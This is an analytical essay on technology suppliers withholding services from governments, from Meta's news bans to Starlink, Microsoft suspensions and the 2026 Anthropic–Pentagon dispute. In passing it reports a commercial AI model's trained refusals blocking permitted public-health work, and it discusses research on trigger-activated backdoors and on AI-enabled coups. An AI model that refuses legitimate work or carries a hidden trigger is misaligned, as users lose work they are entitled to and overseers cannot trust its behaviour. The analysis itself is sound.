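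A cloud company can rent the processors that a ministry was using to another customer within hours if demand is strong and the work does not need special security. Resale makes a threat less costly to carry out, but it offsets only part of the loss. In the tax example, a stoppage would cost the company $268m, of which only $60m was lost profit on the ministry's contract. If resale recovered all of that profit, the stoppage would still cost $208m in damages, fines and lost business elsewhere, compared with $200m for backing down, so the company would still be bluffing, but by a narrow margin. An assessor should therefore worry more about a provider with a waiting list for its processors than about one with empty data centres.

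AI providers can also choose more precisely whom to cut off. Gazprom could not stop sending gas through Ukraine's pipelines without cutting off Bulgaria, and its paying customers' anger was one reason to settle. A cloud company can close one ministry's account and leave a hospital connected. This spares bystanders but also reduces the pressure on the company to give in.

Storage also helps AI customers more than it helps gas or electricity customers. Ukraine's gas reserves shrank every day that it used them, and electricity is expensive to store, but an agency that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without depleting it.

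## Testing it against platform, cloud and satellite disputes

Suppliers of electricity, gas and telephone service mostly wanted money. Technology companies have also withheld services in disputes over laws and over how customers used the services. These disputes are closer to the invented cloud company's threat over a levy. Meta removed news from Facebook in Australia and Canada because new laws would have made it pay publishers.

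### Meta's removal of news in Australia

Australia's code required large platforms to bargain with publishers and let an arbitrator set the price if talks failed. The House of Representatives passed it on 17 February 2021, and the next morning Facebook blocked Australians from seeing or sharing news. The treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, had spoken to the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the previous weekend but got no warning, according to the Australian Treasury's *Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021). The Senate had not yet voted, so no law obliged Facebook to act.

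The block also hit pages unrelated to journalism. InDaily Queensland's *Facebook condemned for shock shutdown as it begins collateral damage clean-up* (2021) reports that three health departments and Western Australia's fire and emergency service lost their pages that morning. Facebook restored these around noon, but some other government pages and many charities' pages stayed blank longer.

Whistleblowers later alleged that Facebook had done this on purpose. Engadget's *Facebook accused of deliberately blocking government and health pages in Australia*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says a team of about a dozen employees bypassed the company's existing database of publishers. They treated a whole website as news if at least 60 per cent of its content shared on Facebook counted as news. Facebook said a technical error had prevented it from exempting government pages as intended. The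 documents fit either explanation, since a hurried team might also choose a crude rule. Either way, a health department lost a service because of a dispute between Facebook and the treasury.

On 23 February the government announced four amendments, set out in the Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021). Before applying the code to a platform, ministers would have to consider its existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice. Up to two months of mediation would come before any arbitration. A platform could also pay publishers different amounts in the normal course of business without breaking the rules. The government confirmed that the code covered a platform only to the extent that it carried news, so Facebook could still avoid it by removing news again. Facebook's news ban lasted nine days, according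 to SBS, an Australian public broadcaster.

Both sides gained something. Parliament passed the law a week after the block began, and Meta signed deals with several publishers. But ministers never applied the code to any platform, and in March 2024 Meta announced it would not renew its deals.

In August 2026 Australia made removing news much less useful to the platforms. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) describes a levy of 2.5 per cent on the four companies' local advertising revenue unless they strike deals with eight news businesses. The companies owe it whether or not they carry news. Spending on these deals reduces the levy, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). A finance ministry could design a similar levy on cloud companies, which they would still owe after they stopped serving public bodies.

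### Meta's removal of news in Canada

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. That August, months before the act took effect, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and it has kept it off for more than three years.

The ban seems to have done Meta almost no harm. *Meta's Canada news ban fails to dent Facebook usage* (Reuters, 2023) cites two tracking firms that found little change in Canadians' use of Facebook during the first month. Officials had estimated that complying with the act would cost Meta about C$62m a year, so removing news was the cheaper choice.

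Publishers lost much more. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared Canadian outlets' engagement (likes, comments and shares) over about three weeks before the ban with the same weeks a year later. Engagement fell by 85 per cent on Meta's platforms and by 43 per cent across five social networks. About 30 per cent of the local outlets that had been active on social media stopped posting anywhere. Engagement on the other networks rose by 600,000 a month, but the net loss was still 8.2 million.

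Small outlets seem to have depended on Facebook most. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025), which covered only Facebook pages, found that engagement fell by about 64 per cent for national outlets and 85 per cent for local ones.

These figures probably overstate the ban's effect on readership. Engagement is a poor measure of how many people read an article, and Facebook had been sending fewer readers to news sites for years. Reuters reports that visits from Facebook to a sample of popular Canadian news sites had already fallen by about 74 per cent between 2020 and July 2023. The observatory also gets part of its funding from the government department responsible for the act.

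Even so, the ban put little pressure on ministers. Publishers bore most of the loss, and a year later only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the ban. When wildfires drove thousands of people from their homes in August 2023, ministers accused Meta of brinkmanship, but Meta kept the ban in place. The federal government stopped advertising on Meta's platforms, but it had been spending only about C$10m a year there, far too little to change Meta's decision.

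Google had threatened to remove news from its search results too, but it settled in November 2023. The government exempted it in return for C$100m a year, compared with the C$172m officials had estimated under the draft rules. Google got a large discount without carrying out its threat. The deal expires in 2029, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026).

*Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) reports that the Canadian government said in January 2026 it had "no intention" of changing the act. American trade pressure may yet achieve what Meta's ban has not. *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (The Canadian Press, 2026) relays a Politico story, based on an unnamed official, that Meta and the government were close to a deal before Canada broke off trade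 talks with the United States in August. In return for an exemption, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two posts at the body that distributes Google's money.

The culture minister would not discuss the report. In November a Meta executive said the matter would "very likely" be settled in the trade talks. Heer interprets this remark as a pressure tactic in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026). On 2 December the union Unifor, which opposes an exemption, wrote to the minister that any deal worth less than Google's C$100m a year would be a step backwards (Unifor, *Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

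Canada has given way to this kind of pressure before. In June 2025 it dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and no company had to suspend a service. Canadian taxpayers are paying for much of what the platforms were meant to fund. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, puts new or renewed public support for culture and news in the 2026 budget at roughly C$1.5bn.

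### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's Starlink network provides internet access by satellite. Within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers were using it to direct artillery and drones, and hospitals were using it where landlines had failed. Singh and Reuel distinguish company actions that strengthen a state from those that weaken it. Starlink did both, because it helped Ukraine fight but made its army dependent on one company.

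Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, personally decided some of the limits. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography originally reported that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack with naval drones. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that Starlink had no coverage there and that Musk had refused an urgent request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He had refused to extend the service, not withdrawn it, but the attack still failed.

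Reuters made a more serious allegation in July 2025, reporting that Musk had ordered engineers in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including parts of Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and an attempt to encircle a Russian position stalled, though it later succeeded. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. If the report is right, Musk withheld a service during a battle, but nobody has described a demand that Ukraine could have met to restore it, so the case doesn't fit the definition of coercion.

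SpaceX also asked the Pentagon that September to take over the cost of Ukraine's service, which it estimated at almost $400m for the next twelve months. CNN published the request in October, and within two days Musk said SpaceX would keep paying. The Pentagon signed a contract the following year.

Ukraine could not have replaced Starlink quickly. By early 2025 it had around 50,000 Starlink terminals, while the European company Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 there. Eutelsat hoped to add thousands within weeks, but its equipment cost more and its network had less capacity.

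In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals agreement. Musk denied the report. In March he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse without Starlink, then promised never to switch it off. Ukraine signed a revised agreement at the end of April. Ukraine also needed American weapons and diplomatic support, so it's impossible to say how much the fear of losing Starlink contributed.

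The American imaging company Maxar was more clearly acting on a government's orders. In March 2025 Washington paused intelligence sharing and military aid to Ukraine, and Maxar suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government imagery programme. Within a week Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington ended the pause. Satellite images were only part of what Ukraine had lost, but the United States got a major policy concession in days, partly through a private supplier.

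### Musk's threat to retire Dragon

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump suggested saving money by ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately". He withdrew the threat about five hours later, after a stranger on X advised him to cool off.

NASA had poor alternatives to Dragon, the only American spacecraft then taking crews to the International Space Station. One Dragon was docked there to bring four crew members home. Boeing's Starliner had not flown since its first crewed test in 2024, when thruster failures and helium leaks led NASA to bring its two astronauts back on a Dragon. Russia's Soyuz carried three people at a time, so the station's usual crew of seven might have shrunk to three. NASA would also have had to ask Russia for more seats during the war in Ukraine. Northrop Grumman's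 Cygnus could deliver cargo, but it burns up on its return and was then launching on SpaceX's rockets. Getting another American crew vehicle into regular service would probably have taken more than a year.

SpaceX also had a great deal to lose. Its contract to fly NASA's crews was worth almost $5bn, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, had put the value of all its government contracts at about $22bn. It also needs government licences to launch rockets. Retiring Dragon would have given the government strong reasons to use these contracts and licences against the company.

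Trump's threat was hard to carry out too. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a White House review had found most of SpaceX's contracts vital to NASA and the Pentagon. Neither man got a concession, but Musk's threat still hurt SpaceX. According to the Washington Post, NASA and Pentagon officials urged its competitors to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster. The cloud company in the leverage estimate risked a similar loss when its threat frightened other customers.

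The episode also supports keeping p, the chance that a provider carries out its threat, above zero even when carrying it out would be irrational. One angry person controlled the company, and the only visible check on that person that evening was a stranger's advice.

### Microsoft's three suspensions

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended services to the court. But Microsoft confirmed that a sanctioned official had been disconnected, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

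Both versions could be true, because one person can lose an email account while the institution keeps its contract. They don't establish who closed Khan's account. Khan replaced his email quickly, but the court needed longer to reduce its dependence on Microsoft. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Microsoft has promised European governments stronger protection against suspensions.

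Nayara Energy is a private Indian company, partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and Teams services. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled.

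Microsoft seems to have cut off Nayara out of caution about European law. Nayara's refinery kept running throughout, though at a reduced rate because the sanctions had made it harder to ship and sell fuel. Anthropic, by contrast, suspended two Claude models in June 2026 under a direct order from Washington. A company that suspends service out of caution can reverse its decision without anyone's permission, so suing or lobbying the company itself is worthwhile.

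Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was over a limit on what customers may do with its services. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and some of its employees had been protesting for months about its work for the Israeli military. On 25 September, after a review, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept supplying other services, including cyber security.

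The unit had time to prepare. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Dutch data centre within days of the first report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the suspension had not damaged the military's capabilities. Public pressure got Microsoft to enforce its terms, but there is no evidence that this ended the surveillance.

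### When firms won concessions

| Case | Why the firm acted | Harm while it lasted | Time to replace | Firm's own loss | Counter-powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta in Australia, 2021 | Own judgment, over a pending law | No news; emergency pages down for hours | Longer than the nine-day ban | Probably small | Legislation | Law passed with amendments, news restored |
| Meta in Canada, from 2023 | Own judgment, over a new law | Outlets' engagement down 43% | More than a year | Close to zero | Legislation, state advertising | Act unchanged, ban continues |
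| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Own judgment | Reported loss of front-line communications | Months at least | Little at first | Few | Service continued, Pentagon contract |
| Dragon, 2025 | Own judgment, in a quarrel | None, as the threat lasted five hours | Probably over a year | Billions in contracts at risk | Contracts, launch licences | Threat withdrawn |
| Microsoft and the court's prosecutor, 2025 | American sanctions | One official's email | Quick for email, months for office software | The court's later switch | Few | Prosecutor and court turned to other suppliers |
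| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | Caution about EU sanctions | Email and Teams for eight days | Days for email | Some trust in India | Indian courts | Service restored |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, 2025 | Use limit, under public pressure | Some storage and AI services | Days to weeks | Probably small | Other suppliers | Services stayed off, data moved |

The two clearest policy concessions came while governments were still settling the rules. Australia amended its code before parliament passed it, and Canada reduced the amount Google would have to pay while it was drafting regulations. This fits the research on capital strikes, which found that states depend on investors most when a policy is expected but not yet in place. But these are only two cases, and governments also amend bills for other reasons.

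A threat that a company can carry out without losing anything does not necessarily work. Meta's threatened ban in Canada was entirely credible, since Meta carried it out, but the ban did little harm to the government. In the leverage estimate, p was 1 but L, the government's total loss, was small, so the government still lost less by refusing than by giving in. Australia's government also lost little from the ban itself, but it wanted Facebook to keep paying publishers, which gave it a reason to compromise.

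Firms did worst when the customer or its government had power over them. Musk risked billions in contracts and got nothing from his threat. Microsoft restored Nayara's service soon after being taken to court in India, though Microsoft's lawyers may also have changed their minds about what European law required.

None of these companies shut down a government's computer systems to change a law. Musk's threat to withdraw Dragon came closest, but he was responding to a threat from Trump and backed down before anyone could see whether his own would work. There is therefore too little evidence to predict how a finance ministry would respond if its tax system stopped. The evidence on Starlink is also weak, because it depends heavily on unnamed sources and Musk's changing statements.

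The customers that moved within days were replacing email or had weeks of public warning. Email is one of the easiest services to replace, so these cases can't show how long a benefits agency would need to replace a model it had tuned to its own rules.

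## The Pentagon and Anthropic, and whether a supplier may refuse

Microsoft cut services to an Israeli intelligence unit under a use limit already in its terms. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a contract should include two such limits. Their dispute produced an unusually detailed public record of what an AI supplier can do to a military customer, and two American courts drew opposite conclusions from it.

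### From negotiation to ultimatum

The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

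Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording to be added to all the department's AI contracts.

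Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Or he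 might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

The Pentagon's two threats implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to buy from and too important to lose. A government could believe both, since a supplier's unreliability matters most when the government can't do without it. But removing a product from every military system makes little sense if the government is considering forcing the company to supply it instead.

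Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, and said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

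Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", although he had just described Anthropic as a hostile party in an official memo. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March.

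### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

Michael's four-page memo was the government's entire written case for the label. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits.

The evidence in the California court contradicted this, and the government did not dispute that evidence. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Once installed, the model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company also can't see what the Pentagon's staff type into it. Software in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the software cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and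 its cloud contractors test before deciding whether to install it.

The two use limits were therefore only promises in a contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a newspaper, as Microsoft did. Anthropic could then have gone to court or declined to supply the next model.

The government's explanation of the danger changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the danger of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

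Poisoning is possible. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they had trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and that standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. The court accepted that the Pentagon's tests were adequate because the government offered no evidence to the contrary, which doesn't prove that the tests would catch a hidden flaw. But any supplier of a large model could hide such a flaw, including those that accept "all lawful uses".

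An AI model may also refuse a government's requests because of how it was trained. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Nobody at Anthropic had decided to obstruct the agency. The refusals came from training that Anthropic had done earlier for the general public, and the company worked with its partners to fix the problem.

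The Pentagon's Claude would be closest to the air-gapped system in the customs agency's inventory. The inventory should also record which tasks the model itself refuses. An agency can find most of these by testing the model on its real work before installing it, but may miss unusual requests that arise only in an emergency.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its opening brief to the appeals court. Each statute has its own definition of the term.

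| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add an unwanted function maliciously, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a covered IT product |
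| To what end | To spy on the system, disrupt it or degrade it | To spy on the product, disrupt it or otherwise manipulate how it works |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 label | The § 4713 exclusion alone |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not open insistence on a contract term. She found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The statute also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures would not work, and Hegseth had asserted this without giving reasons. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, also notes that the Pentagon passed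 over ordinary procurement channels.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the decision on how Claude might behave, without needing to find that Anthropic could switch it off. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a current overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

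The wording of § 4713 probably made this easier. It can apply to a company that is not an adversary, and "manipulate" can cover acts that are neither secret nor hostile. At the hearing in May, the judges had shown concern about unpredictability. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

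The majority's evidence looks weaker when compared with the California record. The only refusals described there involved the commercial model, which the Pentagon was not using. The dispute over the operation seems to have begun when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in it. Nobody established what the executive's concern was, Anthropic took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. If unpredictability is enough to make a model a supply chain risk, every large model is one, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

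The courts also disagreed about free speech. Both accepted that the constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of limits on AI and that the government's measures harmed the company, so the question was what had prompted those measures. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon signed the $200m agreement, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the contract talks failed.

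Judge Lin pointed out that the same limits had caused no trouble for two years, and that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement. Michael had also written in his memo that the risk rose partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's statement was both the final refusal of the contract term and a public criticism of the government. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since it came two days before the statement and depended only on the contract term. The breadth of the penalties supports Judge Lin, because the Pentagon could protect its own systems without forbidding a boot supplier to use Claude for payroll. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for that ban. They also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to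 the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, so each court may have been partly right about the measures it reviewed.

Judge Lin held that fair procedure required the government to warn Anthropic and hear its answer before acting. The majority in Washington found it enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it object afterwards, which § 4713 allows in urgent national security cases. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon considered the objections and reaffirmed the label on 3 June.

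Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. At the May hearing she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress's statements suggest that it had different threats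 in mind.

The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, but those are few cases on which to base a forecast. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it.

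### Who threatened whom

Anthropic never threatened to withdraw Claude. It was willing to continue under the two limits or to leave in an orderly way, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch. A company trying to exploit the Pentagon's dependence would hardly have made that offer. Anthropic also had no way to stop the installed model. The dispute was about limits on how Claude could be used, and Anthropic did not withhold service to coerce the government.

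The Pentagon's threat meets Nozick's conditions for coercion, except that it failed. Hegseth set out a demand, a deadline and a penalty, and Anthropic had good reason to believe him. Refusing to buy Claude would have been an ordinary commercial decision. On Wertheimer's account, the threat to apply the label was coercive only if the label would violate Anthropic's rights, and the two courts disagree about whether it would.

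The ministry's calculation also applies to a threatened company. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100m a year, so the threatened loss was at least twenty times as large. On financial grounds alone, Anthropic should have given in unless it expected the courts to protect it.

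But conceding would have harmed Anthropic mostly in non-financial ways. The company said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and it may also have feared losing employees who had joined for that purpose. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 27 days after the two posts, which kept the losses well below the estimate. The separate exclusion under § 4713 stayed in force.

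It is harder to tell how much the Pentagon depended on Claude. The 180-day deadline gives a rough upper limit on how long the Pentagon expected replacement to take. The Treasury removed Claude by the end of the first week, but removing a tool is easier than replacing what it did. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude and told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to do this work earlier.

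Military work was probably harder to move to another supplier. Hegseth insisted on months of continued service and considered compelling it, although he had told Amodei that other suppliers were available. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, saying that judges should not manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the order, which weighed this against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company.

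The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, and White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it.

Few other governments could copy Hegseth's threat. A foreign ministry can stop buying Claude, but it can't frighten a large share of Anthropic's other customers into leaving. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that Pentagon contractors may now be more careful about publicising their disputes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complains that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk.

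### The argument against a private veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His rhetoric reflects a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can rewrite the law, but voters have no such power over Amodei. Elected institutions have already decided what soldiers and spies may do, so a company that adds its own restrictions puts its judgement above theirs on matters of life and death.

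The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. It added that a supplier's ability to withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a narrower point in April, saying that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to radio station WFMD.

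AFPI is right about the operational risk, and a power company or satellite network poses the same risk. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier or prepare a fallback, but it doesn't show that the refusal was illegitimate.

The best reply to the argument about democracy is that a supplier's refusal to sell something doesn't veto a government decision if the government can get it elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal meant only that the Pentagon had to use a different model for two kinds of work. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to a press report in the California court's record. The government could also run an open-weight model or pay for one of its own.

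The reply fails if every supplier refuses. Since about 2011 drug manufacturers have stopped selling American states the drugs they use in executions, and in 2016 Pfizer closed off the last open-market source of approved ones. Capital punishment remained lawful in those states, and their voters had not asked to end it. Some states postponed executions. Others bought from small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, or changed their method, as Alabama did when it executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas in 2024. The manufacturers could not block executions entirely, but together they obstructed the policy of elected governments for years.

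Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends on how long it would take to replace the supplier for that particular task. In 2026 several companies could supply the Pentagon, so the complaint about a veto was exaggerated. It would be much stronger if one developer were years ahead of the others, or if all of them adopted the same limit.

### The argument for refusal as a check

A ruler who wants to spy on a whole population or stay in power illegally has always needed many people to do the work. Some of them refuse, leak documents or work slowly. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace these people and so remove one of the oldest obstacles to seizing power. A supplier that won't let its model do such work partly restores that obstacle.

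A promise to use AI only lawfully is a weaker protection than it appears, because the executive decides first what is lawful, often in secret. The law can also lag behind the technology. An agency might lawfully buy location records, licence-plate sightings and shopping histories, which had limited use when analysts had to read them one at a time. With AI, it could combine them into a file on every citizen without breaking any law.

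In a close precedent, after the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency asked American telephone companies for their customers' call records without court orders. USA Today reported in 2006 that one company, Qwest, had refused. Reportedly, Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to seek approval from the secret surveillance court, but the agency declined and hinted that Qwest might lose classified contracts. Other companies reportedly complied, although two of them disputed the report. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government had relied on for a later version of the programme did not authorise it.

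Qwest's doubts were reasonable, but its refusal did not stop the programme, because the agency could still use other companies. Similarly, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of work but did not prevent the Pentagon from doing that work with another model. Anthropic also could not have told whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits.

A more worrying objection is that a company can use the same freedom for bad ends. A chief executive who is free to refuse support for unlawful surveillance is also free to refuse support for the lawful defence of an ally, as critics accused Elon Musk of doing near Crimea. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves warn that the leaders of AI companies could try to seize power.

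Refusal is therefore a poor safeguard if other suppliers are willing, and if there are none, it gives one company a dangerous power. Its defenders can still argue that a refusal takes time to get around and can force officials to defend a plan in public. The Pentagon had been negotiating in private over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and then had to explain in two courts why it wanted none beyond existing law. Officials also risk a leak each time they approach another company.

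A law passed by Congress would be a much better limit than a company's terms, because it would bind every supplier and courts could enforce it against the government. The case for allowing refusals is strongest where no such law exists yet, or where there is good reason to think the executive is breaking one.

A government that punishes a refusal gives up part of this protection. The public loses little if the government takes its business elsewhere, but if it imposes a penalty that threatens billions in unrelated revenue, other suppliers learn to comply with the next request, whatever it is.

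### Fixed limits and case-by-case vetoes

Both sides in the dispute used the word "veto" loosely. A supplier can refuse in several ways that leave the customer in very different positions.

| Form of refusal | Who decides | When the customer finds out | Can the customer plan for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, published before the sale | The supplier, once | Before signing | Yes, by buying another model for those tasks |
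| Fixed limit with exceptions on request | The supplier, at each request | When it asks, perhaps during an operation | Only by assuming that the answer will be no |
| Refusal trained into the model | Nobody at the time, as it follows from earlier training | In testing, or in use | Partly |
| Remote cut-off | The supplier, at any time | When the service stops | Only with a fallback |

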